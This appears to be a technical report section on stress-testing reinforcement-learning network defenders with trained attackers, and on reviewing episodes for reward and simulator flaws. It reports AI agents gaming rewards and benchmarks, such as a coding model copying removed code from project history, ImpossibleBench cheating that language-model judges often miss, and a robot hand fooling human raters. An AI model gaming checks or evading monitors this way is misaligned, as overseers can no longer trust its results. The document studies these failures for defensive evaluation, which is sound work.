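The winner of the first CAGE challenge shows how closely a defender can fit the scripted attackers it trains against. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) describes it as one policy trained against B-line, another trained against Meander, and a third that only chooses between them. In the competition it faced those two scripts and Sleep, but never an attacker that suited neither specialist. The winning team's own paper, *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives average returns over 100 steps of −8.09 against B-line and −4.58 against Meander. The paper adds that, on average, the attacker never compromises the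 operational server, because each step of compromise would lose 10 points. The averages don't quite show this, since an attacker that held the server for one step in half of all episodes would lower the mean by only 5 points.

*Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (2024), by Miles, Farmer and colleagues, reports the same problem in a British defence research programme. The programme's early experiments produced defenders that overfitted to hard-coded attackers, which also needed rewriting whenever the network changed.

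### Freezing the defender and training an attacker

The alternative is to train an attacker against one particular defender:

1. Freeze the defender, so that it stops learning.
2. Train an attacker against it. From the attacker's side a frozen defender is just part of the environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning works.
3. Measure on new episodes how much more the trained attacker achieves than the present ones.
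4. Retrain the defender against the new attacker and the old ones together.
5. Freeze the new defender, train another attacker from scratch, and repeat.

Step 3 measures exploitability. Let U(d, a) be the attacker's average payoff when defender d meets attacker a. The exploitability of d, relative to the present attacker a, is

E(d) = max U(d, a′) − U(d, a),

where the maximum runs over every possible attacker a′. Since a is itself one of those attackers, the true value can't be negative. Nobody can search every attacker, though, so in practice the tester puts in the best one that training has found, and the result can then come out below zero.

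Published figures for exploitability aren't always comparable because papers define it differently. *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), defines it as the sum of what both sides could gain by switching strategies. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, by Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), uses the larger of the two gains. The attacker's gain is the relevant figure for testing a defender.

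### Double oracle and its deep-learning form

This invented example shows why step 4 mentions the old attackers. An attacker can reach the factory's server by either of two routes, and the defender can guard only one. The table gives the points the defender loses, all of which the attacker gains.

| | Attack through the user subnet | Attack through the enterprise servers |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the user subnet | 2 | 6 |
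| Guard the enterprise servers | 10 | 2 |

Suppose the defender guards the user subnet, and a trained attacker goes through the enterprise servers and gains 6. The defender retrains against that attacker alone and guards the enterprise servers instead, and its loss to that attacker drops to 2. The next attacker goes through the user subnet and gains 10. This cycle can continue forever, with each round of retraining appearing to solve the problem.

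The double oracle algorithm avoids the cycle by keeping every policy it has found. McMahan and colleagues introduced it in 2003, according to the survey. It starts with a few policies for each side and repeats these steps:

1. Find an equilibrium of the game restricted to the current policies. An equilibrium is a pair of mixtures (probabilities for playing each policy) such that neither side would gain by changing its own mixture alone.
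2. For each side, find the best reply to the other side's mixture among all possible policies.
3. Add the replies to the lists. If neither reply improves on the current mixture, stop.

In the example, the algorithm might start with the defender guarding the user subnet and the attacker coming through it. The attacker's best reply is to switch to the enterprise servers, and in the next round the defender's best reply is to guard those. With both options on both lists, the defender's equilibrium is to guard the user subnet with probability p, where the two attacks gain the same amount:

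2p + 10(1 − p) = 6p + 2(1 − p).

This gives p = 2/3 and an expected loss of about 4.7 whichever route the attacker takes. A defender that always guarded the same route would lose 6 or 10, depending on the route, against an attacker that knew which one it guarded.

Random choice matters in practice too. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) applied double oracle to security alerts. Analysts have time to investigate only a few of these alerts, so if they always rank alerts in the same order, an attacker can pick attacks whose alerts they rarely reach.

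Double oracle always reaches an equilibrium of the full game if the number of policies is finite and each best reply is exact. But it may have to add every policy first, and Bighashdel and colleagues cite a proof that it can take exponentially many rounds when the players don't see the full state. Computing even one exact best reply is infeasible in a network simulator.

Lanctot and colleagues introduced the version for large games, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), in 2017. PSRO trains each reply with deep reinforcement learning (or any other search method) and estimates the payoffs by running the simulator. It also lets the user choose which mixture the new policies train against. The equilibrium of a short list can be a poor training target because it can give zero probability to policies that will matter later, so some variants give every policy on the list at least a small probability.

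Most of the simulation is used to estimate payoffs. With 20 defenders, 20 attackers and 1,000 episodes per pairing, a tester would need 400,000 episodes, and adding one policy to each side would take another 41,000. Lanier and colleagues reduce the number of episodes by simulating the pairings most likely to affect the equilibrium and predicting the rest with a learned model. They also simulate some pairings at random, because policies that the model treats as similar can have very different payoffs.

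### What the attacker should earn

Everything so far could run on the defender's own reward, with the attacker earning its negative. Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, set up their game this way, as do Tong and colleagues. For a frozen defender d with proxy return J₁(d, a), such an attacker solves

maximise −J₁(d, a) over a.

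A score attacker looks for situations in which the defender loses points, so it finds only outcomes that the reward already penalizes. This makes it good for finding weaknesses in the defender's policy, but the attacker gains nothing by causing a kind of harm that the reward ignores.

To expose a reward flaw, the tester needs a harm attacker. It earns the harm H recorded by the independent measure, provided that the defender's proxy return stays above a threshold τ:

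maximise H(d, a) subject to J₁(d, a) ≥ τ.

The threshold could be the defender's usual return against the scripts, so that the harm happens in episodes whose scores look normal. Training can use the same adjustable weight as the direct search for harmful policies, but the attacker learns instead of the defender. The attacker is therefore partly rewarded for keeping the defender's score up.

The tester should record both numbers whichever attacker is in use.

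| Defender's proxy return | Harm | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | A policy weakness, if another defender could do better |
| Falls | Stays low | The reward penalises something harmless, or the independent measure misses something |
| Stays above τ | Rises | A possible reward flaw or simulator flaw |
| Stays above τ | Stays low | This search found nothing |

CAGE 2 shows why a harm attacker is useful. Under Kiely and colleagues' formula, the defender incurs no penalty for an intruder with ordinary user rights. A score attacker therefore goes on to take root access and disrupt the factory. A harm attacker that earns a point per step for each enterprise server whose files it can read could stop at user rights. If it held all three servers for 90 steps, it would earn 270 points, and a defender that never used Restore would finish with a perfect return of zero. Retraining on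 the same reward would not reward the defender for removing the intruder.

The case is less clear if the attacker can trigger false alarms that make the defender restore the operational server. Each restore interrupts the factory, yet a score that includes fourteen of them would still be normal for a good defender against B-line. But a defender that recognised the false alarms would lose no reward, so the reward does favour better behaviour here. Training a fresh defender on the unchanged reward against this attacker would help locate the fault. If the new defender reaches a higher return and the harm disappears, the old policy was mainly at fault. If the harm remains when the return is as high as any defender can get, the reward or the simulator is at fault.

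The same test helps with a score attacker. Some attacks succeed against every possible defender, and losing to one of those isn't a weakness.

None of the cyber-defence studies below trained a harm attacker with a threshold on the proxy return, so they mostly found policy weaknesses.

### Evidence from CAGE 2 and PrimAITE

*AI vs. AI*, a poster by Miles from the consultancy Frazer-Nash, reports the best-known exploitability figures for cyber defence. BAE Systems had built a framework that trains successive generations of attackers and defenders, then combines the defenders into a group weighted by the equilibrium probabilities. Exploitability fell from 39.52 to −12.50 in the network simulator CAGE 2, with an attacker trained by PPO. It fell from 0.01938 to 0.0036 in PrimAITE, another network simulator, with an attacker produced by a genetic algorithm. The two simulators use different payoff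 scales, so the PrimAITE numbers aren't evidence of a safer defender.

The poster says that an exploitability value of zero or below means the attacker couldn't find a good reply, "which is our desired outcome". This is a fair description of the search, but true exploitability can't be negative, because the attacker could always keep using its earlier tactics. A value of −12.50 means that the newly trained attacker did 12.5 points worse than the tactics already available, so PPO failed to find even those. This could be because the defender became very hard to attack or because the attacker trained badly, and the value alone isn't enough to tell which. The poster also doesn't report the number of training runs or how much the results varied between them.

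Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025) describe a similar method in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*. They extend double oracle so that several learning methods can each propose a reply, which makes the result less dependent on one algorithm. Because training so many replies takes a lot of computation, they also speed up training with potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policies unchanged.

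The improvement in exploitability relates to weaknesses in the defender's policy. The poster reports no measure independent of the reward, so a defender could reach −12.50 even if its reward ignored lost working time or stolen files.

### An adversarial policy in CybORG

In the University of Edinburgh master's thesis *The Art of Digital Deception*, Meijer (2024) trained an attacker against a frozen defender in a modified version of CybORG. The attacker had no access to the defender's neural network and could influence the defender only by taking actions in the computer network that changed what the defender observed.

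The defender did well against the original scripts, but its ability to protect the operational server fell by more than 40% against the trained attacker. This is more informative than a fall in return because it describes a result the owners care about. The weakness is almost certainly in the policy, not the reward, because the standard CAGE reward penalises disruption of the operational server more heavily than anything else.

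### Language models that write the attack

*Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effects. It tests four defenders in CAGE 4, where several agents defend a network together, and one in another simulator, CyberWheel. To create an attacker, a language model with 7 billion parameters reads a summary of earlier attacks and writes a plan. A second model turns the plan into a Python program that runs for the whole episode, so the models don't choose actions one at a time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the planning model, separately for each defender. The planner's reward adds points for milestones such as gaining higher privileges or disrupting a service, and subtracts points for failed exploits and invalid actions.

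For comparison, the researchers trained a more conventional attacker with PPO. The table gives the defender's average return, so lower numbers mean a more effective attack.

| Defender | Scripted attacker | PPO attacker | Trident attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 4, graph network | −202 | −311 | −2,084 |
| CAGE 4, HMARL3 | −133 | −272 | −850 |
| CAGE 4, HMARL4 | −941 | −315 | −2,242 |
| CAGE 4, independent agents | −171 | −262 | −1,717 |
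| CyberWheel, PPO | 4,575 | −66 | 36 |

(HMARL3 and HMARL4 are two versions of a team that splits the defence into sub-tasks.)

Masukawa and colleagues summarise the CAGE 4 results as an average performance loss of 628%, compared with 36% for the PPO attacker. The average gives a lot of weight to defenders that had lost little against the scripted attacker. HMARL4's losses rose by 138% and the graph network's by 930%. All four defenders still did far worse, across 500 episodes and three independent runs.

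The attacks could be simple. In one example from CAGE 4, the generated program makes a change that a person could have written in a few minutes. The default script gives all hosts equal priority, while the generated program gives the highest priority to hosts where it has root access and the lowest to those it has only discovered.

A weak attacker can give misleading results, as the HMARL4 row shows. If the attacker's payoff is taken as the defender's losses, the same defender's exploitability would be about −626 when measured with the PPO attacker, which looks excellent, but about +1,301 with the Trident attacker. In CyberWheel, the PPO attacker reduced the return slightly further than Trident did, so neither method is always better. A tester should train several kinds of attacker and report the worst result.

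In CAGE 4 these are policy weaknesses, because the defenders' own reward recorded the damage. CyberWheel is harder to judge because, according to the paper, its reward reflects the defender's success with decoys. One of the generated programs treats a host as a likely decoy after repeated failures and abandons it. An attacker that avoids decoys could lower such a reward without harming any more real servers. A separate count of servers lost would show whether the return fell because protection failed or because the reward depends too much on attackers attacking decoys.

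### CyGym and its successors

*CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) presents a simulator in which the attacker's gain can differ from the defender's loss. Each device generates pieces of work that have a value to the defender. Work fails if no available device can run it, for instance because the defender has taken a machine offline to reset it. The defender then loses the value of that work, but the attacker doesn't gain it.

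An attacker rewarded only for its own exploits is more realistic than one in a zero-sum game, but it has no reason to provoke the defender into shutting down machines, even if that would do the most damage. The tester therefore can't assume that a realistic attacker will find every serious failure, and should train a harm attacker whose measure of harm includes the work lost to shutdowns.

The CyGym study modelled Volt Typhoon, a campaign in which state-sponsored attackers have quietly compromised American infrastructure since at least 2021. Both sides' equilibrium strategies tended to outperform simple rules. The researchers also varied the importance of productive work relative to security, which tests how that weighting affects the defence. The study compares policies under a given reward and doesn't report a reward flaw.

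The two papers from 2026 mostly reduce the computation needed to train attackers repeatedly. MetaDOAR, the method in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, learns to select a small set of devices and considers actions only on those, which makes training possible on networks of up to 20,000 devices. Lanier and colleagues tested their payoff sampling on CyGym and on a new game in which the hosts are language-model agents that an attacker can subvert with hidden instructions. When simulations were most limited, payoff sampling found less exploitable equilibria than the other methods they compared. Separating reward flaws from policy weaknesses was not a goal of either paper.

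### The Go attacks

The most famous example of a trained adversary beating a very strong agent comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo, a program stronger than any human player. The attackers won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, most notably failing to protect a large group of stones arranged in a loop, though they didn't play Go especially well themselves. Human experts could learn the trick and beat the program without a computer's help.

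KataGo is trained to win and penalized for losing, so its defeat by an opponent trained against it is a nearly pure example of a policy weakness. The defeat also shows that an agent's good performance against ordinary opponents, even strong ones, is little evidence of how it will do against a new opponent trained to beat that particular agent.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the weakness by training on hand-built positions, by repeating rounds of attack and retraining, and by using a different type of neural network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, most of which found new versions of the same looping trick. A tester who retrains a network defender should therefore also train new attackers against it, even if it beats the old one.

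### Finding failures that almost never happen

A good defender may fail so rarely that an attacker gets almost no signal to learn from. If one episode in 100,000 ends in disaster, an attacker that starts with random tactics could train for days without success.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, noticed that weaker versions of an agent, such as those from earlier in its training, often fail in situations related to those where the final agent fails, but much more often. They trained a model on the weaker versions' failures to predict which situations are dangerous, then used it to choose situations for testing the final agent. On simulated driving and control of a humanoid robot, this method found catastrophic failures orders of magnitude faster than testing in random situations.

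The method can also estimate how often failures occur in normal use, even though it focuses on dangerous situations. If situation x has probability P(x) in normal use and the tester picks it with probability Q(x), the tester counts each failure in x as P(x)/Q(x) of a failure. A failure in a situation that is 1,000 times more common in testing than in normal use therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure. For this to work, the tester must have some chance of picking every situation in which the agent might fail.

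With a network defender, the tester would save checkpoints throughout training and train attackers against the early ones first. An attacker that has learned to break a weak defender can then continue training against the final one. This is less useful if the final defender has a weakness that earlier versions didn't have.

### How the method goes wrong

An approximate best reply gives only a lower bound on exploitability. A search that finds no better reply therefore supports only a modest conclusion, which Bighashdel and colleagues quote as "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE" (a Nash equilibrium, as described above). Similarly, an equilibrium with almost no exploitability within a list of policies may still be vulnerable to a dangerous attacker that isn't on the list.

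Small errors in the attacker's choices can add up to a large underestimate. The MetaDOAR paper proves that if each choice falls short of the best by at most ε in long-run value, the whole policy falls short by at most ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and a shortfall of 0.1 per choice, the underestimate could be as large as 10 points, or one step of disruption in CAGE 2. The proof assumes the player can work out the full state, so the bound is only a rough guide.

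Attackers also get stuck during training. Miles, Farmer and colleagues describe a project that trained an attacker to reach a target on a small network. At first the attacker kept repeating the same action, and gradually reducing the learning rate fixed the problem. Before trusting a low exploitability figure, the tester should check that the attacker can beat a deliberately weak defender and do at least as well as the scripted attackers against the real one. If the new attacker does worse than B-line, the search has failed, regardless of the defender's score.

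Training can also cycle, as in the two-route example. Keeping old attacker policies helps only if the defender continues to face them. The tester should test each new defender against every attacker so far and plot the worst result, since the result against the latest attacker can improve every round without any overall progress.

Tong and colleagues give their attacker full knowledge of the alerts, past investigations and the defender's policy, which no real intruder could have. They argue that in a zero-sum game a less informed attacker can only do less damage, which makes this a safe assumption for designing a defence. It is less helpful for deciding which faults to repair first, because some of the attacks may depend on that knowledge. Masukawa and colleagues, by contrast, forbid their attacker to read hidden facts from the simulator, such as which hosts are decoys. It makes sense to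 run both versions and treat attacks that work without privileged knowledge as more urgent.

A trained attacker can exploit the simulator as easily as a defender can. It might rely on the fixed order of moves within a time step, or on one of the CAGE 2 bugs, which Emerson and colleagues think probably influenced defenders' strategies. The tester should replay a successful attack in a second simulator, or on a small real network, before concluding that the defender's policy or reward is at fault.

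Finally, the attacker's reward may be wrong. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduces PAIRED, a method that trains an adversary to build environments for two agents, a protagonist and an antagonist. The adversary's reward is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's, which discourages it from building impossible environments, where both agents would fail equally. But the adversary can widen the gap by building environments that suit the antagonist's particular habits, as well as by exposing a general weakness in the protagonist.

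A tester who trains an attacker on the difference between two defenders runs the same risk. The tester can check for it with little extra work by swapping the defenders' roles and training the attacker again. If each defender looks weak only when the attacker gains from its losses, the comparison reflects the attacker's reward more than the quality of either defender. Running the attacks against a third defender that wasn't used to train the attacker would help show which attacks expose a more general weakness.

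## Inspecting the top-scoring behaviour

The searches produce hundreds of high-scoring policies and many thousands of recorded episodes. Some of these policies may protect the network in ways nobody expected, and others may do harm that the independent measure doesn't count. Telling them apart takes human judgement, but a person can closely study only perhaps a few dozen episodes, so the tester has to choose those episodes well.

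### Choosing which episodes to review

The episodes with the highest returns are a good place to start, because training favours the behaviour in them, but a single high return may be luck. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) audited the CAGE 4 simulator and two defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, whose code and trained networks are publicly available. The competition's evaluation script fixes the random numbers for the simulated network but not for the defender's own choices. Those choices accounted for about 89% of the variance in KEEP's episode scores. The tester should therefore save both sets of random seeds, so that episodes can be replayed, and review a typical episode from each policy as well as its best.

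The tester should also pick episodes where the proxy reward and the independent measure disagree. One simple way to find them is to add up how unusual the two numbers are:

D = (G − average G) / s_G + (H − average H) / s_H

Here G is the episode's return, H is the harm in it, and s_G and s_H are their standard deviations. An episode with a return 1.5 standard deviations above average and harm 2 standard deviations above average has a D of 3.5, which puts it near the top of the list. Calculating D separately for each attacker makes sense because every defender gets a high return against a quiet attacker.

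A disagreement can also expose a fault in how the code computes the reward. In CAGE 4, a Restore takes five steps, and the simulator silently discards any command sent to an agent that is still busy, but it still deducts a point if that command was a Restore. H-MARL Expert normally checks whether an agent is busy before sending a command. When Rice and colleagues switched that check off, its average return fell from −136 to −282, although the actions carried out on the network were identical at every step of all 100 episodes. The whole difference came from penalties for discarded Restores. Anyone comparing only the returns would have concluded that one defender was much worse.

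Some episodes are worth inspecting because the behaviour in them is unusual, even if both scores seem normal. To find them, the tester can describe each episode with the numbers used in the diversity search, such as the share of hosts restored, and repeatedly pick the episode that differs most from those already chosen.

Inspecting a few dozen random episodes is also useful. If 10% of episodes contained a visible problem, a random sample of 30 would have only a 4% chance of including none of them. This kind of estimate isn't possible with episodes picked for being extreme.

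### Counting before watching

A dramatic replay can make a rare event seem typical, so the tester should count what the defender does before watching any replays. Besides the counts of which hosts are hit and where the defender acts, Hicks and colleagues recommend recording the kind of attack and the defender's average mix of actions. The tester should also record who is harmed, for example by counting the hours that each group of staff can't work.

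The counts for KEEP show how much a table can reveal. They are averages over 100 episodes of 500 steps each.

| | Restore | Remove |
|---|---|---|
| Commands carried out per episode | 77.1 | 102.6 |
| Aimed at a machine with an intruder on it | 45.6% | 24.1% |
| Aimed at a machine with an alert since its last Restore or Remove | 71.6% | 53.9% |

At any given time, intruders were on about 19% of the machines that the defender could act on, so KEEP's Removes were only slightly better targeted than random ones. About 42 Restores per episode went to machines with no intruder. The reward deducts one point for each, the same as for a useful Restore.

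The last row suggests a reason. Ordinary users' work sets off false alerts in CAGE 4, and KEEP seems to treat many of these alerts as intrusions. Rice and colleagues warn that their reconstruction may overstate the alert figures. Whether this is sensible caution or a nuisance depends on how much the owners mind 42 unnecessary interruptions. Some wasted Restores are unavoidable because the defender can't see the true state, so the count alone doesn't show that the reward is at fault.

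Rice and colleagues first counted correct Restores using each machine's state after the Restore had finished. By then the intruder was gone, so every successful Restore looked like a mistake, and the measured share of correct ones was a fraction of 1%. They corrected this by using the state just before the Restore finished.

Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, did a similar analysis of two CAGE 2 defenders. The defenders generally cleared an infiltration within one or two steps, but between 40% and 99% of their attempts at certain important actions had no effect. These ineffective attempts are the closest thing to an odd strategy in the published studies of CAGE 2 defenders. The return may barely reflect them, since Restore is the only action that carries a penalty in CAGE 2. On a real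 network, a useless action still takes time that the defender could have used for something else.

### Which information the defender relies on

Counts describe what a defender does, but not which information it responds to. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* set out to test whether CAGE 2 defenders had learned to protect the network or did so only as a side effect of some unintended objective. The researchers hid one kind of information at a time from trained defenders and measured how far their returns fell. The average return of the defender trained against Meander fell from about −18 to −781 without information about the attacker's access to machines, but only to −45 without information about scans. A second method, SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a decision, also ranked access first and scans second for every defender.

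The researchers took this as a sign that the defenders know they need to remove attackers. The result makes it unlikely that the defenders ignored intruders, but it doesn't show that they removed them in a way the owners would accept. The CAGE 2 reward depends heavily on the attacker's access, so any agent that had learned to score well would need information about that access, even one that exploited the reward. An agent that let an intruder in and restored the machine every time, like those that Bates and colleagues trained, would use it to choose which machine to restore.

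A much simpler count in the same study was more informative. The baseline was the winning design from the first CAGE challenge, in which a trained controller chooses between the B-line and Meander specialists. Over the first four steps of an episode, the controller correctly identified B-line 77% of the time and never identified Meander. The choice matters because the older B-line specialist averaged −17 against B-line and −201 against Meander.

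The researchers replaced the controller with a rule that picks the Meander specialist for the rest of the episode if it finds scans of two different hosts in the first four steps. The rule chose correctly in every test, but an operator reading it could easily spot a weakness. An attacker could move like B-line for four steps and then start exploring, which would leave the defender with the wrong specialist. This would be a weakness in the policy, not the reward, since the reward would record the damage.

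### Hodoscope

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, developed the best-measured method for finding suspicious behaviour that nobody has described in advance. They tested it on language-model agents that write software, not on protection agents. It compares the behaviour of different groups, such as several models doing the same tasks, and directs a human reviewer to actions that are unusually common in one group:

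1. Split each agent's record into individual actions, such as reading a file or running a test.
2. Have a language model summarise what each action did and why, leaving out names and other details specific to the task.
3. Turn each summary into a list of numbers (an embedding), so that similar summaries have similar numbers, and project these onto a two-dimensional map.
4. Estimate how densely each group's actions fill every part of the map, and subtract the average density of the other groups.
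5. Show the reviewer the map with the over-represented areas in red, or a list of actions to read in order.

For group g at point x on the map, the difference in step 4 is

Δ_g(x) = f_g(x) − average of f_h(x) over the other groups h,

where f is the density of a group's actions. To order the list, Hodoscope multiplies a weight based on Δ by the distance to the nearest action already on the list. The reviewer therefore sees actions that are distinctive of the group and different from one another.

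Zhong and colleagues discovered a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark that removes code from software libraries and asks agents to rewrite it. The map for one model, MiniMax-M2.5, had a distinctive cluster of commands for reading a project's history. The benchmark's designers had left the original code in that history, and the agent was copying it. After the maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and its average running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds.

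Four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the scores are close to multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests the test had 16 tasks. These models therefore probably lost two tasks each, and MiniMax-M2.5 lost five. A loss of two tasks could partly be chance, but the longer running time and the copied code leave little doubt that MiniMax-M2.5's loss was real.

The researchers also measured how many actions a reviewer must read to reach the first clear exploit. Besides Commit0, they used ImpossibleBench (a set of coding tasks that no agent can pass honestly) and runs of the IQuest-Coder model on the SWE-bench benchmark in which the project history accidentally included future fixes. The table gives averages over ten repetitions.

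| Test | Exploits as a share of the group's actions | Hodoscope | Hodoscope without comparing groups | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 4 | 62 | 91 |
| IQuest-Coder on SWE-bench | 3.3% | 3 | 4 | 29 |

Hodoscope reduced the amount a reviewer had to read by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random sampling. Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where exploits were rarest. In the other two tests, starting with the densest parts of one group's map worked almost as well. The summaries were important for IQuest-Coder, where a reviewer without them would have had to read 31 actions. Cheaper language models did about as well as the default ones.

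These figures count the actions up to the first one that matched a fixed rule, such as an edit to a test file. They apply only to a reviewer who would recognise the exploit on sight. The researchers reviewed each case themselves in less than ten minutes, but someone less familiar with coding agents might take longer or miss the problem.

### When every group shares the fault

The formula for Δ shows when the method fails. Suppose a harmful behaviour makes up a share p_g of the actions in group g and occupies its own area of the map, with the same shape k(x) for every group. In that area f_g(x) = p_g k(x), so

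Δ_g(x) = (p_g − average p of the other groups) × k(x).

The difference is large if the behaviour makes up 17% of one group's actions and none of the others', but it is zero if the behaviour makes up 17%, or even 90%, of every group's actions. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that very rare misbehaviour may not form a visible cluster.

With no differences to guide the list, Hodoscope orders actions only by how far apart they are on the map. In the tests, this did worse than reading actions at random. On ImpossibleBench, for example, the reviewer would have had to read 149 actions instead of 91.

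For a protection agent, the natural groups to compare are training runs with different seeds, but these share a reward. If the reward has no term for users, every run may disrupt them equally, and comparing the runs will not reveal the disruption. At least one group should come from outside these runs, such as a script of the human defenders' standard procedure or an agent trained on a quite different reward. To find simulator flaws, the tester also needs a group of episodes from a second simulator or a small real network, because groups that share a simulator may all exploit the same bug.

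### A log for comparing defenders

Nobody seems to have used this kind of comparison to test a network defender's reward. The nearest precedent is Lukas and Garcia's *Exploring Agent Behaviors in Network Security through Trajectory Clustering*, which clusters the action sequences of trained network attackers. What follows is therefore a proposal.

The standard CAGE 4 log isn't detailed enough. According to Rice and colleagues, it contains the actions carried out and the observations at each step, but not the reward for that step, the true state of the network or the commands that the simulator discarded. It shows a discarded command as Sleep. Rice and colleagues had to build their own recorder to get the missing information. A log for comparing defenders could have one row per command, with fields like these:

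| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Command sent | Restore |
| Command carried out | Restore |
| Role of the target | User machine |
| Evidence available to the defender | One alert, 12 steps ago |
| True state just before the command took effect | No intruder |
| Reward for the command | −1 |
| Effect on users | One person offline for five steps |
| Earlier restores of this machine | 6 |

A short program could turn this row into the summary "restored a clean user machine for the seventh time". The summary includes the count because Hodoscope compares single actions, and one Restore looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that six came before it. It leaves out the machine's name so that the same behaviour on different machines counts as one category.

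A network defender has so few commands that the tester can compare categories directly, without embeddings or a map. Suppose restores of clean user machines make up 12% of a trained defender's commands and 2% of the commands under the standard procedure. That ten-percentage-point gap would put the category near the top of the list, and the reviewer would watch several of those episodes. But fixed categories can hide behaviour nobody planned for, so the reviewer should also read some rows that fit their category poorly.

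### Who should judge

If a language model reviews all the episodes and finds nothing wrong, that is weak evidence against a type of misbehaviour that nobody has described to it. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 one action from the SWE-bench runs, in which an agent had looked up the correct fix in the project history, and asked whether it was suspicious. The model called this "a routine investigation step". When they described the known exploit and asked again, it flagged the action at once. This is a single example, and the model saw the action without the rest of the episode, so it doesn't show how often models miss such behaviour.

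Describing known exploits to a judge doesn't always help either. On ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to the instructions for four language-model judges. They measured how often each judge gave a random dishonest run a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. This rate rose from 62% to 68% for GPT-4o-mini and from 68% to 71% for GPT-4.1, hardly changed for GPT-5.4-nano, and fell from 97% to 93% for GPT-5.4-mini. At a 5% false-alarm rate, GPT-5.4-mini caught 86% of the cheating without the examples and only 58% with them. The researchers suggest that the examples may have narrowed what the stronger judge looked for. Testers should therefore try a judge with and without examples on episodes already labelled by people. Language-model judges are most useful for finding more cases of a problem that a person has already identified.

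Somebody who knows the asset, such as the engineer who runs the factory's servers, should make the final decision. That person should see the counts first and then the selected episodes. The returns should be hidden because they might make a bad episode look respectable. It helps to mix in unlabelled episodes of the standard procedure, since people may object to any unfamiliar defence just because a machine produced it. For each episode, the engineer can say whether they would accept the behaviour from a member of staff and who would have complained about it. If they consistently reject episodes with high returns and accept ones with lower returns, the tester has good reason to suspect the reward or the simulator.

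Even an expert can only judge what the replay shows. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues in which people watched pairs of short videos of a robot hand and chose the one in which the hand came closer to grasping an object. The robot's reward came from those choices. The camera showed the scene from only one angle, so people couldn't see how far the hand was from the object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it had grasped the object when it hadn't. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

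In that experiment, the viewers' choices were the training signal, so the robot was directly trained to look successful. An engineer who reviews episodes only after training doesn't influence the agent this way. But if the tester keeps changing the reward until the engineer stops objecting, the process starts to select for agents that look good in the replay.

A replay based on a network defender's alerts has the same weakness as the single camera. The network looks clean whenever the alerts stop, even if the intruder is still there but quiet. The reviewer needs to see the alerts alongside the true state from the simulator and a third display showing which users can work. Together, these are enough to expose a defender that only appears to have removed an intruder, provided the simulator records the intrusion correctly.

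## Repairing the reward and deciding when to stop searching

When an engineer rejects a high-scoring episode and the tester traces the fault to the reward or the simulator, the designer has to fix it. The fix may discourage good defence or push the agent towards a harm that the reward still doesn't count.

### Choosing a repair

The most direct repair is to add a penalty for the harm. In the one-machine example with scripted policies, if each step offline loses 0.2 points, disconnecting the machine scores only 0.1 points less than investigating. A small change to the simulator could reverse that ranking, so a designer might prefer a deduction of 0.5. The owners would then have to agree that ten steps offline are as bad as two and a half steps with an intruder on the machine, because both would lose 5 points.

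A penalty applies only to what the code can detect. If the reward penalizes disconnecting machines, a defender can avoid the penalty by blocking their traffic at the firewall instead. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes six toy tasks for a small language model, each with an exploit that has a detectable form and an undetectable one. Without intervention, training converged on the detectable form, and reward penalties failed to suppress the undetectable one. The researchers tuned the tasks to produce this behavior, so the result shows that penalties can fail this way, but not how often they do.

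Some penalties would depend on a language model that judges whether the agent has cheated. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) tested such a judge on 3,632 runs in which language-model agents had cheated on computer tasks. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the judge caught 82% of the cheating when it could read an agent's written reasoning, but only 44% when it saw just the actions and their results. The lower figure is more relevant to a network defender like those in CAGE 2, which writes down no reasoning.

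The designer can instead set a hard constraint, which limits the harm without giving it a price:

maximise J₁(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

Here C(π) is the average harm per episode and d is the most the owners will accept. Owners may find it easier to name a limit than an exchange rate. Training can use the same kind of adjustable weight as the direct search for harmful policies, so the constraint acts as a penalty whose size is set automatically during training.

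Harm below the limit has no effect on the return, so the agent may use up the whole allowance. A limit on the average can also allow bad episodes. A defender that restores no machines in 19 episodes and 100 in the twentieth meets a limit of five restores per episode on average. If the limit is too tight for any policy to meet, the trained agent will break it.

The strictest constraint removes an action, for example by forbidding the defender to restore the operational server. This prevents every unnecessary restore of that server, but an attacker that gains root there can stay permanently, because only Restore removes root access in CAGE 2.

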